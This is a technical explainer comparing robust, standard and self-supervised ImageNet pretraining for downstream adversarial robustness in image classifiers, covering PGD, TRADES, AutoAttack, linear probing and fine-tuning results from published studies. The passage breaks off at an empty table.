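# Robust ImageNet pretraining and downstream adversarial robustness: how it compares with standard and self-supervised pretraining

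## What is being compared, and how is downstream robustness measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Developers rarely train one from scratch for a small task. They usually start with a network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, very often ImageNet, whose most used version (ImageNet-1k) holds about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They then replace the final classification layer with a new one that has random weights and keep the rest, called the backbone. Fine-tuning trains the resulting network on the developer's own task, called the downstream task, such as telling apart bird species or aircraft models.

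Networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned do well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on photographs altered to fool them, even when the changes are too small to see. The main remedy is to train on such altered images, which a developer can do during pretraining, fine-tuning or both. How much pretraining matters depends heavily on which alterations count as attacks and how thoroughly the tester searches for them.

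### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified image but that the classifier labels differently. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum distance allowed between the two. The most common distance measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A digital photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 4, about 1.6% of the full range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124. Each change is small, but the attacker can change all 150,528 numbers in an image of the usual ImageNet input size, 224 by 224 pixels, at once, each in the most damaging direction.

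A robustness figure means little without its norm and its ε. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, call 4/255 the standard ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet. Work on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images in ten classes, mostly uses 8/255. Other norms limit the total change instead of the largest one, so their radii are on a different scale. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by the full 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance of about 6.1, three times the ℓ2 radius of 2 that Singh and colleagues use.

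Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images that the finished model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs the images within a specified budget.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single optimisation problem, which most later work has kept:

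$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with label y from the data distribution D, and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

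No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. A forward and a backward pass through the network give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that has left the budget back to its edge. For the earlier red value of 120, suppose the budget is 4 levels, the step is 2 and the random start is 121. If the sign stays positive, the value goes to 123 and then to 125, which the projection clips to 124. An older attack,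 the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Adversarial training runs this search on every batch of training images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. It is slow because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass. Mądry and colleagues found that it needs a considerably larger network than ordinary classification, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the images by class.

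This form of training never uses the clean images directly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss that does, under the name TRADES. Their starting point is that robust error splits exactly into two parts: the images that the model gets wrong anyway, and the images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has a term for each:

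$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when x' replaces x, without using the true label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it 1/λ) sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a small residual network, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, β = 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. They measured robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, which is almost 8/255.

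Some of that conflict can be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues describe a line on which the correct label flips at every interval of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly fails at every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example proves only that an unavoidable conflict is possible, because real photographs of different objects are rarely that close together.

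"TRADES" can refer to slightly different procedures. Zhang and colleagues search for the x' that maximises the divergence. The large fine-tuning comparison in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead perturbs images to maximise cross-entropy for both TRADES and classic adversarial training, so only the loss differs.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Robust accuracy is the percentage of images for which a search finds no adversarial example. The search can fail because no such example exists or because the search was poor, and the percentage doesn't show which.

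Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. This was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 model, but Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and showed that it was badly wrong for many later defences. They attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

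When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero and computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. A network can reach this state just by having very large logits, the raw scores that the last step converts to probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no prediction and makes the model no safer, but it can make the attack fail. When Croce and Hein divided the logits of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the same PGD attack succeeded far more often.

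Their replacement, APGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. A second version replaces cross-entropy with the DLR loss, a ratio of differences between logits that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

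AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two use APGD, one with a cross-entropy loss and the other with a targeted DLR loss that pushes the image towards each of nine chosen wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety matters because a model that blocks gradients may still be vulnerable to random search.

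AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one of 49 models from recent papers, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points. It also changed the rankings. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, far below the 44.0% of the older model by Mądry and colleagues. An adversarially trained ImageNet model fell from 33.4% to 27.6% at 4/255. The targeted DLR attack alone reduced that model's accuracy to 27.7%, while Square Attack alone reduced it only to 46.8%.

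So a gap of five or six points between two papers can come entirely from the choice of attack, and PGD and AutoAttack figures are not directly comparable. AutoAttack figures are also upper estimates, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy next to its best known accuracy, which is lower if a stronger attack has been found. Sample size adds some noise, since Singh and colleagues test on 5,000 ImageNet images, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 points at 50% accuracy.

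Accuracy at a single perturbation budget also doesn't show how a model performs at smaller ones. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) therefore adds "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero up to the target budget. This metric can rank a model with high clean accuracy above one with slightly better accuracy at the target budget, which suits a user who expects weak attacks more often than strong ones.

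### The pretraining regimes

The backbones under comparison differ in what their developers trained them to do and in what they trained them on.

| Pretraining | Training task | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Name the class of an unperturbed image | ImageNet-1k, or ImageNet-22k (also called 21k), with about 14 million images in some 22,000 categories |
| Robust | Name the class of an adversarially perturbed image | ImageNet-1k |
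| Image-text (CLIP) | Match each image in a batch to its own caption | Image-caption pairs from the web; LAION-2B has about two billion |
| Masked image modelling (MAE, EVA-02) | Predict the hidden patches of an image | ImageNet without its labels, or larger collections |
| Self-distillation (DINO) | Match the output that a slowly updated copy of the network gives for another crop of the same image | ImageNet without its labels |

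Of the two masked methods, MAE predicts the missing pixels, while EVA-02 predicts features that an image-text model computes for the missing patches. Captions therefore influence EVA-02 indirectly, although its own pretraining uses none.

Standard and robust pretraining use the same labels and usually the same images, but robust pretraining adds adversarial perturbations to the images. The other regimes differ from standard pretraining in several ways at once. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 backbones. The five robust ones were all trained with classic adversarial training on ImageNet-1k, while the image-text ones were trained on LAION collections, which are far larger. If an image-text backbone beats a robust one downstream, the reason may be the captions or the extra images. Some backbones also combine regimes or datasets: six had supervised training on a larger version of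 ImageNet and then on ImageNet-1k, and two had image-text training followed by supervised training.

### How developers make a robust ImageNet backbone

Singh and colleagues start robust pretraining from a finished standard model rather than from random weights. The model most often comes from timm, a public library of pretrained image models. They then train it adversarially on ImageNet-1k for 50 to 300 epochs (passes through the dataset), with two or three steps of APGD per image at 4/255.

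The standard model is not robust when adversarial training begins, but its loss on clean images is already low, which gets the optimisation through its difficult early phase. With 50 epochs and light data augmentation, starting from a trained standard model instead of random weights raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 39.1% for a small vision transformer and from 37.1% to 41.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. Clean accuracy rose by about five points in both. Starting from a standard model also let Singh and colleagues use heavy augmentation (cutting, mixing and distorting the training images), which had made ConvNeXt training fail from random weights. With heavy augmentation and 300 epochs, ConvNeXt-T reached 48.6% robust accuracy.

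A still better standard model did not help further. Starts that had seen ImageNet-21k changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points.

Training compute is easiest to count in forward-and-backward passes per training image. Ordinary training needs one per epoch, two-step adversarial training three, and three-step adversarial training four. For ConvNeXt-T with a modified input layer, robust accuracy was 47.5% after 150 passes per image and 50.2% after 1,200, so eight times as much compute added 2.7 points. These counts exclude the standard training that produced the starting model. Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 83.5% to 72.9% for InternImage-T, another convolutional network.

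Robust backbones also vary considerably in how robust they are. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, an older ResNet-50 reaches 33.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while their best large ConvNeXt reaches 56.3%. The newer backbones are standard models with a long adversarial training phase added, so robust pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning are more similar than their names suggest. The main difference is that robust pretraining runs the adversarial phase on more than a million varied photographs, while adversarial fine-tuning runs it on the downstream dataset.

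### Four combinations, and how much of the network to update

Fine-tuning can use unperturbed downstream images (ordinary fine-tuning) or perturbed ones (adversarial fine-tuning). Pairing each with the two kinds of supervised pretraining gives four combinations.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | No adversarial training at any stage | Adversarial training on the downstream data only |
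| Robust pretraining | Adversarial training on ImageNet only | Adversarial training on both |

Comparing robust and standard pretraining under ordinary fine-tuning tests whether robustness learned on ImageNet survives further training on clean images. Under adversarial fine-tuning, the same comparison tests whether robust pretraining adds anything beyond what the downstream adversarial training would provide by itself. A large advantage under one kind of fine-tuning therefore doesn't imply an advantage under the other. Self-supervised backbones can be added to both comparisons. Like standard backbones, they are usually trained without adversarial perturbations, so the question is whether their features or their larger datasets make up for that handicap.

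Each cell also involves a choice of which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, so it adapts best to an unfamiliar task but can also overwrite what the backbone learned. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new final layer, which can only reweight the existing features. If small perturbations already change those features a lot, the linear layer can do little to compensate, even when it is trained on adversarial images.

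Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between full fine-tuning and training only a new final layer. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and prompt tuning learns a few extra input vectors that the network processes along with the image patches.

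Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute even when few weights are trained, because the attack must still run through the entire network at every step. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that, with the usual ten attack steps, it takes roughly ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. For that reason, the paper compares 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with both linear probing and a short run of five epochs.

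### Why the choice matters in practice

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that nearly all widely used backbones in public repositories are non-robust. Robust pretraining takes more compute, and most backbone developers aim for general-purpose features and leave robustness to whoever does the fine-tuning. Someone with a few thousand medical scans can therefore choose from a small set of robust backbones, mostly trained on ImageNet-1k, or from many more standard and self-supervised ones.

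Skipping pretraining is rarely a good option, because adversarial training needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, yet the two most robust models in Croce and Hein's evaluation at 8/255, with robust accuracies of 59.5% and 56.0%, both used additional training data. The best model without extra data or pretraining reached 53.4%. Many downstream datasets have only a few dozen images per class.

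## Does robustness survive ordinary fine-tuning?

If a backbone trained adversarially on ImageNet stayed robust after ordinary fine-tuning on unattacked photographs, developers could skip adversarial fine-tuning, which takes roughly ten times as much compute. In most experiments, however, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removes most of the robustness. Training only a new final layer keeps much more when the downstream images resemble ImageNet photographs, but it can keep none when they don't.

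### What a frozen backbone guarantees

Write g(x) for the feature vector that the backbone computes for an image x and passes to the final layer. The final layer has one weight vector W_j per class and gives class j the logit W_j·g(x). If the model predicts class y, its margin over another class j is the difference between the two logits:

$$m_j(x)=(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x)$$

A perturbation δ changes the features, and the margin becomes

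$$m_j(x+\delta)=m_j(x)+(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The prediction therefore cannot change if, for every other class j and every δ within the budget,

$$m_j(x)\;>\;\|W_y-W_j\|_2\;\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

Suppose a model has two classes, a margin of 3 and weight vectors whose difference has length 2. If an attacker can move the features by a distance of at most 1, the margin falls by at most 2, so the model still predicts the original class with a margin of at least 1. If the attacker can move them by up to 5, the margin could fall by 10, to −7, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to hold. It might still hold, because the margin falls by 10 only if the features move in exactly the opposite direction to the weight difference. A move at right angles to it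 would leave the margin at 3.

The guarantee in this example holds up to a distance of 1.5, which is the margin divided by the length of the weight difference. Larger weights don't extend it. Doubling them all gives a margin of 6 and a length of 4, so the ratio is still 1.5. Training the final layer can find a better direction in feature space, but how far an attack can move the features depends only on the backbone.

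Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this criterion along with a bound on the loss. For a test set of n images, the bound is

$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\; C\,L(W)\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

C limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change, and equals 2 for cross-entropy. L(W) measures the size of the final layer, which for cross-entropy is the length of its longest class vector. The average on the right is the adversarial sensitivity score. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on downstream images before training anything.

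Both results assume that the last layer is linear. The bound also requires a loss that changes at a limited rate. Extending it from one test set to the whole distribution requires a bounded loss, independently drawn images and an extra term for sampling error. The results hold regardless of the pretraining method or the norm that defines the attack.

The inequalities also hold for a fully fine-tuned network, as long as the score is computed after fine-tuning. Linear probing leaves the downloaded backbone g unchanged, so its score can be computed in advance. Full fine-tuning changes g, so the earlier score no longer describes the network in use. Nern and colleagues found that this earlier score did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

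### How much survives when the backbone stays frozen

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 5/255, then trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size. The backbone had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet under 20-step PGD. The new classifier reached 88.3% clean and 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 68.9% and 15.2% on CIFAR-100. With a standard backbone, clean accuracy was slightly higher, but robust accuracy was only 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% on CIFAR-100.

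Some robustness therefore transfers without downstream adversarial training, but less than direct adversarial training provides. The same architecture, trained adversarially from random weights on the enlarged CIFAR images, had robust accuracies of 53.1% and 29.5%. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, however, transfer without downstream adversarial training gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust backbone.

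In experiments by Nern and colleagues, robustness depended heavily on the downstream images. They froze a robust ImageNet backbone, a WideResNet-50-2, and trained final layers for three datasets: Intel Image (150-by-150 photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets), CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing). They attacked with 20 steps of PGD at only 1/255.

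| Downstream dataset | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the margin criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The score on ImageNet, the backbone's training data, was 1.27. The attack therefore moved the backbone's features about twice as far on the scene photographs as on ImageNet, and about forty times as far on the clothing pictures. Adversarial training had made the features stable around ImageNet photographs but not around enlarged thumbnails. Nern and colleagues attribute the failure to this shift in the data, and they found it whichever way they rescaled the images.

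The theory sorts the three datasets correctly, but its numbers are very conservative. No image that met the margin criterion changed class under attack, as the proof requires, but many images that failed the criterion also kept their class. The loss bound is even looser. For CIFAR-10, the difference between adversarial and clean loss was 4.14, while the bound was about 60. For Intel Image, the difference was 0.14 and the bound was 7.7. A developer can use the score as a warning that a frozen backbone will fail on a new dataset, but not as an estimate of robust accuracy.

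Oddly, Nern and colleagues found less robustness on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 than Shafahi and colleagues found at 5/255. The backbones differ, but whether the attacker perturbs the image before or after it is enlarged may matter more. The attacker can change 3,072 values in the original CIFAR image and 196,608 in the enlarged 256-by-256 version. Robust accuracies on enlarged images are hard to compare unless both studies attack at the same stage.

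The margin argument covers only a linear final layer, so Shafahi and colleagues also tried heads with several hidden layers on top of the frozen ImageNet features. With a standard backbone, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD seemed to rise from zero to 6.6% as they added five hidden layers. They suspected vanishing gradients and switched to an attack whose loss does not saturate. Accuracy fell back to zero, so the extra layers had not made the network robust. With the robust backbone, the networks with deeper heads stayed robust under both attacks.

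### What happens when the backbone changes

Full fine-tuning usually changes both the task and the weights, so it's hard to tell which change reduces robustness. Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the dataset the same. They took networks that were already robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few of their 17 blocks to random weights, and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy was preserved, and even rose slightly, when they retrained only the last blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more. The loss therefore came from replacing robust layers with layers trained on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning is gentler because it starts from the robust weights instead of resetting them.

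Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested six ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/16 and Swin-B transformers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k at 4/255. They fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, with 57 training images per class for the latter. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent, after ordinary fine-tuning. They measured robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in pretraining.

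| What the fine-tuning trains | Caltech256, ViT | Caltech256, Swin | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 80.0 / 6.4 | 87.9 / 0.2 | 97.6 / 9.6 | 98.7 / 0.9 |
| Adapters | 85.6 / 9.7 | 87.4 / 3.9 | 97.7 / 8.2 | 98.7 / 4.3 |
| LoRA | 84.9 / 6.5 | 87.2 / 1.5 | 97.8 / 21.6 | 98.5 / 13.5 |
| Biases | 86.7 / 4.1 | 88.5 / 0.8 | 98.0 / 9.4 | 98.8 / 7.1 |
| Prompts | 85.3 / 9.0 | 86.6 / 11.5 | 97.5 / 10.2 | 98.4 / 14.6 |
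| Final layer only | 82.9 / 32.7 | 85.0 / 47.1 | 89.6 / 19.9 | 90.3 / 21.9 |

On Caltech256, linear probing's robust accuracy was 23 points higher than the next best method's with ViT and almost 36 points higher with Swin, while its clean accuracy was less than four points below the best alternative's. The tradeoff was much worse on CIFAR-10, where linear probing lost more than eight points of clean accuracy and, with ViT, was slightly less robust than LoRA. Hua and colleagues think a frozen ImageNet backbone adapts poorly to CIFAR-10, which fits the large sensitivity score that Nern and colleagues measured on that dataset.

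Ten-step PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower. Testing with AutoAttack could change the size of linear probing's lead, but it would not make full fine-tuning look better, since the fully fine-tuned Swin models had under 1% robust accuracy even against PGD.

### Is feature distortion the cause?

The usual explanation for the loss of robustness is feature distortion. A robust backbone computes features that barely change when an attacker perturbs the image. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts those features to lower the training loss on clean images, and that loss doesn't penalise features that are easy to perturb. If a fragile texture pattern helps to separate two bird species, the model will learn to use it. Linear probing avoids this because it keeps the features fixed.

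If this explanation is right, holding the features in place during full fine-tuning should preserve robustness. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a penalty added to the loss. The penalty was a weight λ times the distance between each image's current features and its features in the original network. They then attacked the fine-tuned networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

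| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Backbone frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With almost no penalty, the robustness disappeared. At λ = 0.005 the model was as robust as one with a frozen backbone and about seven points more accurate on clean images. In a second experiment, which moved from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other, robust accuracy also rose with the penalty, from 1.9% to 17.3%. This is good evidence for feature distortion because Shafahi and colleagues varied how much the features could change while keeping the starting network and the task fixed. The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it preserves robustness indirectly, by keeping the network close to its robust starting point.

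The sensitivity score is another check, since it should rise when fine-tuning destroys robustness. Nern and colleagues measured it before and after full fine-tuning of a robust CIFAR-100 backbone, using attacks at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.98 to 8.93, and robust accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 42.2% for linear probing. On Intel Image, the score rose from 1.05 to 6.86, and robust accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 56.8% for linear probing.

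With their robust ImageNet backbone, by contrast, full fine-tuning matched or beat linear probing. At a budget of 1/255, it gave 38.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.8% for linear probing. On Fashion-MNIST it gave 63.5%, compared with zero, and the sensitivity score fell from 53.2 to 9.0. On the scene photographs both methods gave about 85%. These results complicate the advice to leave robust features alone. If a backbone's features are already unstable on the downstream images, there is little robustness to lose, and training on those images can make the features more stable. It is also easier for a fully fine-tuned model to look robust at this much smaller budget, so the two sets of experiments don't show how the ImageNet backbone would have done at 8/255.

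The results of Hua and colleagues show that the number of weights fine-tuning changes doesn't explain the loss of robustness. Bias tuning changes only a small fraction of the weights, yet on Caltech256 it left the ViT less robust than full fine-tuning did. Prompt tuning changes none of the pretrained weights, but it still lost most of the robustness that linear probing kept. The added prompts change the input to the frozen layers and therefore the features, which a method has to preserve to keep the model robust.

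The new final layer may also contribute to the damage. It starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and cause large updates to the backbone. If those updates caused the damage, training the final layer first and the whole network afterwards should prevent most of it. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, Nern and colleagues found that this two-stage method raised robust accuracy on Intel Image from 7.5% to 27.1%, but gave slightly worse results than plain full fine-tuning on the other two datasets. With the ImageNet backbone, it was the most robust method on all three, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The random weights therefore explain part of the damage in some cases, but continued training on clean images can remove robustness even when the final layer is trained first.

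### Fragile features carry over more easily

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that many fragile features from pretraining survive fine-tuning on clean images. They compared ResNet-18 models fine-tuned from a standard ImageNet backbone with models trained only on the downstream data. In recognising pet breeds, the fine-tuned model had 89.8% clean accuracy and 15.7% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at a budget of just 0.5/255, while the model without pretraining had 60.6% and 40.2%. On CIFAR-10, pretraining left clean accuracy at about 95% but cut robust accuracy from 57.3% to 1.3%.

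To trace the source of the weakness, they built universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. Perturbations built against the ImageNet backbone also fooled the fine-tuned models but had little effect on the models without pretraining. In a test on synthetic images of letters, universal perturbations fooled the pretrained model in the first batches of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the downstream data. The fine-tuned models were therefore still relying on features learned from ImageNet.

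The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. The pet model without pretraining had 40.2% robust accuracy under PGD but only 5.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget, where the fine-tuned model had 1.0%, so most of its apparent advantage came from a weak test. On the flowers dataset the order reversed, with 11.4% for the fine-tuned model and 3.5% for the one without pretraining. The letters dataset shows the clearest harm, with accuracy of 99.7% without pretraining and zero with it, but it is also the easiest task and the least like natural photographs. Standard pretraining can make a downstream model more fragile, but the evidence that it generally does so on natural photographs is weaker than the PGD figures suggest.

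Fine-tuning on clean images can erase robust features and keep fragile ones because its loss depends only on how well a feature separates the classes. It can leave a fragile feature in place if that feature already predicts the label, and it tends to make a robust feature fragile if doing so improves prediction. In all of these comparisons from a standard backbone, full fine-tuning gave more robust models than linear probing, although robustness was weak with both. Zhang and colleagues therefore found the opposite of what Hua and colleagues found on Caltech256, as one would expect if freezing preserves whatever features the backbone has learned, robust or fragile.

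### Better transfer can mean better clean accuracy

The main comparison in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measures clean accuracy, or accuracy on unperturbed images, so it doesn't show whether robustness survives fine-tuning. It covers robust and standard ImageNet backbones transferred to 12 classification datasets. With frozen backbones, the robust models were more accurate on 11 of the 12, including CIFAR-10 (95.5% to 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.1% to 60.1%). After full fine-tuning, they were more accurate on ten, usually by about a percentage point or less.

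This result is surprising because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues propose that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer separately. When they held the training budget fixed and varied the architecture, higher ImageNet accuracy was again associated with higher downstream accuracy. They suggest that robust training produces features closer to those people use, but leave the reason open.

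A fine-tuned model can have high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The fully fine-tuned Swin model of Hua and colleagues classified 87.9% of clean Caltech256 images correctly but only 0.2% under attack, although its backbone was robust. The backbones that transfer best for clean accuracy are often not very robust. Salman and colleagues trained backbones with several ℓ2 budgets and reported that the best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but tended to be about ten times smaller for the other datasets.

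Choosing among several budgets also gave the robust backbones more chances to outperform the standard one. Robust backbones don't always have higher clean accuracy either. Shafahi and colleagues found that their frozen robust ResNet-50 was two to four points less accurate on CIFAR than the standard one. Their standard backbone reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% in the later study, so differences in how the final layer was trained or how the images were prepared probably explain part of the disagreement.

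### A setting in which robustness provably transfers

In one theoretical setting, a robustly pretrained model adapts to new tasks from clean examples without losing robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies in-context learning with a linear transformer, a simplified network whose attention omits the usual softmax step. The model receives N labelled clean examples and one unlabelled, possibly perturbed query in a single input, and predicts the query's label without changing any weights.

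Each task has two classes, whose inputs form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ with a common covariance Σ. A random rotation or reflection, different for each task, then turns both clouds. The mean and covariance are the same in every task, so a new task differs from the old ones only in its orientation. After adversarial pretraining on T such tasks, the model's error under attack exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by at most a constant times

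$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

with high probability. The excess vanishes only when both the pretraining tasks and the examples in the input become numerous. The proof requires enough layers for the complexity of the data, an attack too small to cancel the mean, and training that finds the best weights within a size limit.

Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless μ lies entirely along directions of equal variance. The gap arises because the linear rule that is best without attacks weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Their weights are 1 and 10, and each adds 1 to the average score for the correct class, for a total of 2. But an attacker who can move the input by 0.51 can change the score by 5.1, almost entirely through the second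 feature, because its weight is much larger.

The best robust rule adds a constant to every variance before dividing, and for an attack of this size the constant is 1. The weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, so the average score is 0.51 and the attacker can change it by only 0.26. Adversarial pretraining teaches the transformer to construct this rule from clean examples. This is possible because the right constant is the same for every task, which may not be true of real downstream datasets. The theorem also doesn't address the damage that full fine-tuning does to a backbone, because adaptation here changes none of the transformer's weights.

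Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class tasks built from real images, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. Always choosing the same class scores 50% on a balanced two-class task, so the Tiny ImageNet model gained little usable robustness.

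## How much does a robust start add when fine-tuning is also adversarial?

Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder test for robust pretraining than ordinary fine-tuning, because it makes the standard backbone more robust too. Robust pretraining still gave higher robust accuracy than standard pretraining in every comparison published up to 2024. The gain was 1 to 18 points when fine-tuning updated the whole network, and up to 54 points when it trained only the final layer.

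### Early gains over training from scratch

Adversarial training overfits badly on small datasets. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) notes that a wide residual network can learn to classify every perturbed CIFAR-10 training image correctly but only 45.8% of the perturbed test images. More CIFAR images might close that gap, and the paper tests whether images from a different dataset could too.

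They shrank ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 network on it. Then they fine-tuned the whole network adversarially on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs. The network without pretraining had 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, both in per cent.

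| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
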